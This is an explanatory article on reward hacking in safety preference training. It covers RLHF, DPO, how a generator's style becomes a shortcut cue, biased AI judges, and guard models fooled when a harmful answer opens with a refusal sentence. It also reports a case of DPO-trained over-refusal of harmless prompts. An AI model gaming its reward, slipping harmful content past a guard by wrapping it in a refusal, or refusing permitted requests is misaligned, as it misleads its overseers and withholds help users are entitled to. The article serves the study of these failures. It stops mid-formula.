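# Reward model exploitation in safety training on synthetic preference data from several models

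## Preference training, reward models and synthetic data

Reward model exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when training raises a language model's score on a learned measure of quality without improving the quality itself. In safety training, that quality is harmlessness, and the measure is learned from preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Most such data is called synthetic because language models write the answers, and often mark them too. A dataset is single-model if one model wrote all the answers and multi-model if two or more did.

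Using preference data from several models creates a particular opportunity for exploitation. If one model wrote most of the chosen answers and another wrote most of the rejected ones, the model in training can fit the labels by learning the writers' styles, without learning to tell harmful answers from safe ones. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this failure in safety training by comparing data from one model with data from several.

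### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. Preference training usually comes next, and it suits open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer to imitate. As Zhao (2026) points out in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater can often tell which of two answers is safer without being able to write the ideal one.

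To turn such comparisons into something a computer can optimise, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores fix the odds of each verdict:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability that the labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 2 gives answer 1 an 88% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 4 gives it a 98% chance. Using this model doesn't require believing that human values are a single number. Zhao treats it as a local approximation and notes that real labels also reflect the rater's fatigue, expertise and disagreements about values.

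The hidden scores are unknown, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common construction: take the fine-tuned language model and add one linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Training then minimises a logistic loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser):

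$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

For each pair, the difference between the chosen answer's score and the rejected answer's score is converted into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs, so it is small when chosen answers outscore rejected ones by a wide margin. This is the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, applied to differences in score.

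Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because only the differences between scores count. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a high score does not mean an answer is safe. Even when both answers to a request are harmful, one is still preferred. The loss also has no term for the reason behind a label, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers will lower it, whether that feature is harm, length or phrasing. Most of the problems that can arise with preference data stem from this.

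Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The objective is to find the policy whose answers earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty,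 so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference and a small one lets it move further away to raise the score.

A reward model is trained on only certain kinds of answer, and, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty stops the policy from straying too far from the answers on which the model is accurate. The penalty also preserves some variety in the output. It limits exploitation but doesn't rule it out, because the policy can still move towards answers that the model scores inaccurately if the reward for them exceeds the penalty. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes answers, receives scores and adjusts. The whole sequence, from human comparisons to reward model to PPO, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

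### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because it needs several networks at once and fresh samples from the policy throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a more direct way to optimize the same objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

The derivation begins with a known result. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective above is

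$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

So the best policy takes the reference's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

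$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can compute. They enter through a quantity called the implicit reward:

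$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss on a single pair is then as follows, and training minimises its average over the dataset:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss takes how much more likely the policy is than the reference to write the chosen answer, subtracts the same measure for the rejected answer, and scales the difference by $\beta$. Training pushes this scaled difference up. The loss is the same as the earlier reward-model loss, except that the implicit reward replaces the score from a separate network.

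At the first training step, the policy equals the reference, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap in implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. A loss close to zero therefore requires an enormous shift in the relative odds of the two answers.

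Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is stronger the more the implicit reward favors the rejected answer, so pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

In the original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues generate both answers with the reference policy, so the data is initially on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model being trained. They add that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, which are off-policy because another model generated the answers. When that model is unavailable, they first train the reference policy on the chosen answers to narrow the gap between the model and its data. If several models generated the answers, there is no single model to use as the reference.

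### Who writes, who labels, and how the answers meet

Three choices determine what a synthetic preference dataset contains: the generators, which are the models that write the answers; the labeller, which may be a person, an AI judge, a reward model or a fixed rule; and how the answers are paired. Wang and colleagues separate the first two in their analysis. Pairing should be considered separately too, because the same pool of answers can yield pairs in which both answers come from one model or pairs in which they always come from different models.

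The replies in harmless-base, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, come from a single model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers tried to provoke a 52-billion-parameter language model into harmful behaviour, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. For safety training, the other reply becomes the chosen answer. Harmless-base contains 42,000 of these comparisons. The replies in BeaverTails also come from one model, which Wang and colleagues identify as a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes the BeaverTails labels as separate human preferences for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

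PKU-SafeRLHF, a sibling dataset of BeaverTails, uses answers from several closely related models. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that three Alpaca models, all instruction-tuned models from the Llama family, answered 44,600 prompts. People and AI labelled the answers jointly. Wang and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model among the generators, but Ji and colleagues used it to write prompts, not answers.

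*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the 30,000-entry version, in which the "chosen" answer is the more helpful one and separate flags record whether each answer is safe. The chosen answer can therefore be unsafe. *BSO* swaps the labels when the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drops the pair when both are unsafe. A policy that becomes more harmful after training on the raw pairs may have learned the labelled preferences rather than found a shortcut around them.

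*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a much wider pool of models. For each of about 64,000 instructions, four different models, drawn at random from 17, wrote answers. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It did not score harmlessness, so this is general preference data rather than safety data. The four answers to a prompt allow up to six pairs, each comparing answers from two different models. Because writing style might come to predict quality, Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style would appear on both good and bad answers.

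The Intel dataset orca_dpo_pairs, which Wang and colleagues describe, is an extreme case. GPT-4 wrote every chosen answer and LLaMA-13B wrote every rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, not on the answer's content.

| Dataset | Generators | Labeller | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless-base | One 52B model | Crowdworkers | Two replies from the same model |
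| BeaverTails | One 7B Alpaca model | People | Answers from the same model |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three Alpaca models | People and AI jointly | Answers from the three-model pool |
| UltraFeedback | Four of 17 models per prompt | GPT-4 | Always two different models |
| orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B | Fixed rule | GPT-4 always chosen |

AI labelling of harm goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used an AI model guided by written principles to make the harmlessness comparisons that crowdworkers had made for HH-RLHF. It still used human labels for helpfulness.

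Using several models to write the answers carries different risks from using several to label them. UltraFeedback has 17 writers and one labeller. HH-RLHF harmless-base has the reverse arrangement, with one model writing the answers and many crowdworkers judging them. A panel of AI judges voting on a single model's output would have the same structure. Several labellers can disagree, which makes the labels noisy; Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Several writers produce answers with different textual traits, which training can pick up even if every label is correct. Adding judges may make the labels more consistent, but it doesn't remove the differences between the writers' answers.

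### Proxy reward and true reward

The designer of a safe model has a true reward in mind, roughly that the answers do no harm, but has no formula for it. Training therefore uses a proxy reward learned from labels. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of this distinction between true and proxy rewards. Here, exploitation means that the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same or falls.

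In Zhao's example, raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may learn that length predicts preference, and the policy then pads its answers, which score well but serve the user worse. Wang and colleagues note that in safety data, phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot" can also become markers of a preferred answer. A source cue is a feature of an answer that reveals which generator wrote it but has no bearing on harm. It could become a marker too, wherever one generator's answers win more often than another's.

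Under RLHF the proxy is a separate network with its own errors, and the policy keeps generating new answers, so it can produce high-scoring ones that no labeller saw. DPO has no separate reward model. Saying that a DPO-trained policy "exploits the reward model" can only mean that it has fitted the implicit reward by a shortcut, in which chosen answers outscore rejected ones because of a cue that happens to correlate with the label. Since ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, that cue must already be in the data. Zhao makes the general point that direct objectives "change where the proxy appears" without removing over-optimisation. Applying findings about explicit reward models to DPO, or findings about DPO to PPO, is therefore an inference.

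## How the author of an answer becomes a cue for its label

Suppose a safety dataset is labelled like orca_dpo_pairs, with a large model's answer always preferred to a small model's. Any habit that always distinguishes the large model from the small one, such as a typical length, a stock opening sentence or frequent numbered lists, then predicts the label without error. Harmlessness predicts it less well, because both models refuse many of the prompts and the large model complies with a few that the small one refuses. A reward model can therefore order the pairs more accurately by recognising which model wrote each answer than by recognising harm.

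### A reward with two terms

A toy model makes this precise. It is an illustration only. Each answer has a style $s$, which is 1 for generator A's style and 0 for generator B's, and a harmlessness $h$, which is 1 for a harmless answer such as a refusal and 0 for a harmful one. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_s\, s + w_h\, h$$

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores, so each pair can be described by two numbers, $\Delta s$ and $\Delta h$, which are the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The pair's margin is $w_s \Delta s + w_h \Delta h$, and the reward orders the pair correctly when the margin is positive.

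Let A write every chosen answer and B every rejected one, so that $\Delta s = 1$ for every pair. Many choices of weights then order every pair correctly. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest $w_s^2 + w_h^2$ among those that give every pair a margin of at least 1.

If the chosen answer is always the safer one, every pair is $(1, 1)$ and the only constraint is $w_s + w_h \ge 1$. The smallest weights that meet it are $(½, ½)$. The weights are equal because the two features have the same value in every pair.

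Adding pairs in which both answers are equally safe, $(1, 0)$, introduces the constraint $w_s \ge 1$. A style weight of 1 also satisfies the constraints from the other pairs without any weight on harmlessness, so the solution becomes $(1, 0)$. Adding pairs in which the rejected answer was safer, $(1, -1)$, has the same effect, because the smallest weights that satisfy both $w_s + w_h \ge 1$ and $w_s - w_h \ge 1$ are $w_s = 1$ and $w_h = 0$. In principle, one pair of either kind among ten thousand is enough.

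Under $(1, 0)$, a harmful answer in A's style scores 1 and a plain refusal in B's style scores 0. A policy trained against this reward gains by imitating A but not by refusing. Even under $(½, ½)$, where every label is correct, the two answers get the same score.

When a single model generates all the answers, the style difference is zero in every pair, so the style weight receives no training signal. If the labels are right 90% of the time, no weight can fit every label, and the loss is lowest at a finite weight where the predicted probability matches the observed rate. At that point $\sigma(w_h) = 0.9$, or $w_h = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The reward model therefore learns about harm from noisy labels on one model's answers, though it may not learn about harm from two models' answers even if it separates them perfectly.

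| Pairs in the toy dataset | $(w_s, w_h)$ | Harmful answer, A's style | Refusal, B's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always chosen and always safer | (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |
| A always chosen, usually but not always safer | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| One generator, labels right 90% of the time | (0, 2.2) | 0 | 2.2 |

### Why training drifts towards the maximum margin

The logistic loss contains no term for margins or for small weights, so the choice of the maximum-margin solution may look arbitrary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends towards it anyway. Their theorem covers linear models on data that some set of weights classifies perfectly, and the toy pairs with A always chosen fit that description exactly. On such data no finite weights minimise the loss, because doubling a correct solution always lowers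 it further. The weights grow without limit, and after $t$ steps they are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The direction of the weights therefore approaches that of $\hat w$, whatever the starting point.

The loss gradient from a pair with a large margin $m$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$. Late in training, only the pairs with the smallest margins still change the weights much, and they do so in the direction that widens those margins.

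The theorem gives only the direction of the weights, so the harm weight can be nonzero even though that direction is $(1, 0)$. If A always wins and its answer is safer in 90% of pairs and less safe in 10%, the harm weight settles at $½ \ln 9 \approx 1.1$, half its single-generator value, while the style weight keeps growing. The ranking error also appears well before the limit. When both weights start at zero, pairs in which style and safety agree raise them equally, whereas the reversed pairs raise the style weight and lower the harm weight. The style weight is therefore larger from the first full step, and the harmful answer in A's style outscores the refusal in B's style from then on.

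The theorem carries over only loosely to large networks because it assumes fixed features, whereas a reward model usually learns its own. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys what happens when the features can change. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Training these networks leads to a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not even be a local optimum. Vardi describes the bias as poorly understood for networks with residual connections, which include most language models.

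The optimiser and the length of training also matter. In a simple example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not converge to the maximum-margin solution, and Wang and colleagues ran DPO with RMSprop, which is also an adaptive method. Even plain gradient descent converges slowly. Over $t$ steps, the loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance from the final direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Wang and colleagues made three passes over 10,000 pairs, which is short enough that the starting weights still affect the result, and a pretrained model has already learned a great deal before the run begins.

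Large networks may also have this problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that learns its own features. The true rule is exclusive-or, in which neither input alone predicts the label, and the data also contains a simpler feature that correlates with the label. The simpler feature eventually suppresses the true rule, and it always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Harm plausibly resembles the exclusive-or rule more than style does, since the same sentence can be safe after one request and dangerous after another. Applying the result to reward models is an inference, but it is consistent with the toy example.

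### How the pairing rule creates or removes the cue

The source cue is strongest under the fixed rule, which always labels the stronger model's answer as chosen. Wang and colleagues built several datasets on this pattern, with the target model's own output as the rejected answer. The chosen answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the original dataset, where people had preferred it. Even in the last version, the label in the new pair depends only on where the answer came from, because people had compared the original answers with each other but not with the target model's output.

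The problem is worse in real text, which has many stylistic traits. If $k$ traits all separate A from B, and harmlessness also agrees with the label in every pair, the maximum-margin solution gives each feature a weight of $1/(k+1)$. With nine traits, a harmful answer in A's style scores 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a refusal in B's style. Removing one of the nine traits barely helps, because it only raises the weight on harmlessness from 1/10 to 1/9.

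Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue in the pairs that used the original dataset's preferred answers. In separate runs, they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, removed formatting artifacts, and kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes made the trained model much safer. This is what one would expect if the cue were spread over many traits, though it does not prove that authorship was the cue.

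Wang and colleagues collected answers from six or eleven models and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. When answers are ranked this way, authorship no longer determines the label, but it still predicts the label if some models win more often than others. The weight given to style then depends on why those models win.

In the toy example, suppose that A wins 80% of its pairs against B, while the safer answer wins 90%. If A wins only because its answers tend to be safer, and the labeller's mistakes are random, style adds no information once harmlessness is known. The best-fitting weights on style and harmlessness are then $(0, \ln 9)$. But the labeller may also favour A's style for its own sake. If the exceptions to the two patterns are independent, the weights are $(\ln 4, \ln 9)$, or about $(1.4, 2.2)$. The predicted probability that the refusal in B's style beats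 the harmful answer in A's is then 69% instead of 90%. If A won more than 90% of the time, the harmful answer would score higher.

Those weights are the best with unlimited data, but training on finite data can produce worse ones. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which a true feature always gave the right label and a shortcut gave it about 90% of the time. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the true feature's, and each example also had 298 dimensions of random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, when the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. It had used the shortcut where it worked and memorised noise for the remaining examples, because this took smaller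 weights than relying on the true feature. Puli and colleagues found the same dependence on shortcuts in neural networks. By analogy, if one generator's style is conspicuous and its answers usually win, a reward model could learn to favour that style even if every label is correct.

Their remedy is a loss that falls as the margin grows up to a threshold and rises beyond it. This pushes all examples towards the same margin, and therefore favours a feature that predicts every label. The loss reduced reliance on shortcuts in their vision and language tasks. For preference data, it would suit a ranked pool better than a fixed rule, because when A always wins, A's style predicts every label. In the toy, equal margins on the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ force the harm weight to zero.

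*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on partial imbalances in full-size reward models, although it concerns style and not authorship. The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind four reward models. When only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs that differed mainly in jargon and asked people to judge them. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. When only one answer used numbered or bulleted lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, yet the models' preferences about lists roughly matched people's. So a small imbalance in the data can become a strong bias, but the size of the imbalance doesn't reliably predict the size of the bias.

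Bharadwaj and colleagues countered these biases by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted trait. In the toy example, such a pair is $(-1, 1)$. Adding it to the pairs $(1, 1)$ moves the solution from $(½, ½)$ to $(0, 1)$. The gain was smaller in practice. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. The method may also introduce a new source cue, since GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answers and left the chosen ones unchanged.

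Drawing both answers in a pair from one model removes cues about their source, because a trait shared by all of the model's answers cannot distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. Wang and colleagues had the target model write several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. This rule gave the lowest attack success of those they compared. Traits that vary between answers, such as length or refusal wording, can still act as shortcuts.

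### Pairs too alike to teach anything

Using a single generator carries the opposite risk. If two answers have the same style and are equally harmful, both differences in the toy model are zero, and the pair has no effect on the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the pairs hardest to tell apart did not produce the safest models in their experiments. Such pairs may differ little in safety, or their labels may contradict one another.

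Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, ran into this problem with AIDSAFE, a method in which several AI agents discuss written safety policies and produce a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these texts, then sampled several new ones from it for each of 3,000 prompts. ShieldGemma, a guard model (a classifier that labels text as harmful or unharmful), ranked the samples, and the top and bottom ones became the chosen and rejected texts. Claude 3 Sonnet then graded how closely the reasoning followed the policies. The chosen and rejected sets both scored high, with almost no difference between them, so most of the "rejected" reasoning was sound.

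Training on these pairs with DPO still made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Its rate of safe answers reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 91.84% to as low as 51.82%. These prompts came from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal with innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Kumarage and colleagues call this result overfitting. One possible explanation is that when the samples hardly differ in safety, the guard model ranks them by small differences in caution, and the policy learns that more caution is always preferred.

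Their solution widens the gap while still using one model to write both the chosen and the rejected text. A helper model, which they call an "ear-whisperer", writes a short misleading belief, and they place it before the prompt only when they sample the rejected text. The rejected reasoning then breaks the policies, and the graders' scores for the two texts differ clearly. After DPO on these pairs, the model answered 80.67% of the harmless prompts, and its safe-answer rate on a set of real unsafe requests rose from 85.95% to 94.22%.

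The experiment covers one small model, and Kumarage and colleagues warn that the method works less well on models with strong safety training, which are harder to mislead. The method could also introduce a new cue, because every rejected text follows a misleading belief and no chosen text does. Any change of tone that the belief causes would predict the label as reliably as an author's style does, and scores for policy adherence would not reveal it.

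## How AI labellers misjudge harmlessness

An AI labeller may be an LLM judge (a general-purpose language model that reads two answers and picks the safer one), a jury of such judges whose majority vote becomes the label, or a guard model. If the labeller ranks answers from several generators and favours one generator's style regardless of content, the reward model learns to give style more weight. AI labellers do have such biases, and several concern the wording of refusals.

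### Apologies and other artifacts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 AI judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse, and five models answered them. The answers formed 2,303 pairs. Three people judged which answer in each pair was safer, except for the 1,152 pairs on child sexual abuse, which two specialists judged.

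The researchers then altered the answers with artifacts, meaning surface features that have no bearing on safety. They put an apology in front of an answer, cited an invented source, offered further help at the end, or reworded the answer at greater length. They also tested a fifth artifact, position, by swapping the order of the two answers.

The tie-detection test pairs an answer with a copy altered to include an artifact. The two are equally safe, so the correct verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage the original wins, so 0 is ideal and 100 means the labeller always prefers the altered copy. The win-rate test is closer to labelling multi-model data because it compares answers from two different models. It adds the artifact to every answer from one model and measures how much that model's win rate changes.

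| Judge | Apology, tie detection | Apology, win-rate shift | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
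| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges rated an answer as safer when it began with an apology, even though the rest of the text was identical. Command R Plus nearly always rated the two versions as equally safe, while Command R rated the version with the apology as less safe.

The effect is smaller, but still present, when the two answers really differ. An apology changed a model's win rate by 10 points or more under five of the judges. Position mattered even more in this test, with a shift of 29 points under Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured whichever answer came second. An invented source lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. Extra length and the closing offer of help changed it by at most 2 points, which is surprising because other work often reports that judges prefer long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in earlier tests could also differ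 in quality, whereas their rewording kept the meaning fixed.

A judge with the common bias towards apologies would presumably favour a generator that often apologises over one that refuses curtly, even when their answers are equally safe.

Checking a judge against human verdicts would not reveal its bias towards apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often and still favoured the apologetic copy by 66 points, while Command R Plus, the judge least affected by apologies, tied for the lowest agreement. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with people most of the time. Larger judges generally agreed with people more than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently more robust.

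### Disagreement among newer judges

Those 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may handle a misplaced apology better, but they still don't agree on what counts as a safe answer. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o Mini wrote all the answers, so differences between generators cannot explain the disagreement. The judges gave each answer yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal.

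The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha for the safety verdict was 0.60 on 56 English requests involving violence and other overt harms. It was −0.04 on 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The judges' verdicts matched 74% of the time on the second set, but most judges called nearly everything safe, so their verdicts would often match by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all.

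Even the better result on violence may overstate how well the judges recognise harm. GPT-4o Mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, and agreement on whether an answer was a refusal reached an alpha of 0.90. Some of the agreement on safety could therefore come from recognising refusals, which is much easier than recognising harm.

Style also affected the verdicts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini reword each advice answer in ten ways, changing features such as its formality, its length or where the conclusion appeared, and told it to keep the facts and overall assessment the same. Gemini's safety verdicts matched across versions only 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku's 85%. The other four judges were above 97%, partly because they rarely called anything unsafe. Two generators that give the same advice in different styles could therefore receive different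 labels from the same judge. The study has no human reference labels, so it can't show which judges are right.

### Guard models that mistake refusal for harmlessness

A guard model usually judges one answer at a time. Developers use guards to filter a deployed model's output and to rank answers for preference pairs, as in the AIDSAFE experiment with ShieldGemma. A guard learns from labelled examples, which can contain the same kind of shortcut as a preference dataset.

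In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train guards. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In the other dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A refusal can still be harmful, since an answer can decline in one sentence and supply harmful content in the next, but the datasets contain almost no examples labelled as harmful refusals.

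The counts show that a guard can match most of the labels while learning little about harm. A rule that calls every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would match 89% of the WildGuardMix labels on harmful prompts and 93% of those in GR-Train. The rule only requires detecting refusals, which is what a keyword search for them tries to do.

Feng and colleagues trace the imbalance to a common way of building such datasets. Safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, supply the harmless answers, and models without safety training supply the harmful ones. The label therefore depends largely on which kind of model wrote the answer, much as it does in orca_dpo_pairs.

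WildGuardMix fits this account only in part. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent the prompts to a single suite of eight models, including safety-trained models and several from the less restrictive Dolphin family, with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and the researchers recategorised any that did not match the intended label. Which model wrote an answer may still have predicted its label, since some models follow an instruction to comply more readily than others. Sorting answers into refusals and compliances also makes it hard to classify an answer that does both.

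The labeller may have contributed too. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 95% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 82% of the time on whether it was harmful. If this version of GPT-4 shared the bias towards apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in GPT-4 Turbo, it would have marked some harmful answers as unharmful because they began by declining. Nobody has tested whether this happened in WildGuardMix.

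To measure the resulting errors, Feng and colleagues added refusal sentences to harmful answers without changing the harmful content. They counted an error when a guard had correctly labelled the original answer harmful but labelled at least one of three altered versions unharmful. The three guards trained on the audited datasets made this error on 16% to 38% of the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardMix's test set. Adding neutral sentences changed the verdict for only 1% to 6%. The problem also appeared in LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

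Two guards trained on Aegis2 data did much better, with error rates of about 5% and 6%, close to the rates with neutral sentences. The Aegis2 developers had added 5,200 safe answers written by Gemma 2 27B. Some refuse directly, while others explain the danger, offer different help or change the subject. A guard trained on them cannot rely as heavily on refusal wording to recognise a safe answer. The comparison suggests that these answers helped, but the guards also differ in their base models and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Feng and colleagues did not test whether Gemma's style became a new cue for the "unharmful" label.

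Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. They froze each guard's weights and learned an on-off switch for every attention head and feed-forward neuron. They trained the switches to split these components into a group that gave the correct verdicts and a group that reproduced the shortcut, with a penalty that kept the second group small. They then permanently disabled the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

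The seven guards' average error rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. On BeaverTails, which the researchers had not used for the repair, it fell from 17% to 4%. The guards' ordinary accuracy at detecting harm and their ability to recognise real refusals barely changed. The method requires someone to have already identified the shortcut, because the researchers built its training examples from answers where a refusal sentence had changed the verdict. A source cue spread over many stylistic traits would be harder to target.

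### Preference leakage

A labeller can also favour a model because that model was trained on the labeller's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as the inflated score a judge gives to a "student" model trained on data from the judge or a related model. The student picks up traits of the model that generated its data, and the judge favours those traits.

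Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, and then used the same three large models to judge the students against one another. If $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

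$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) - \mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j) - \mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

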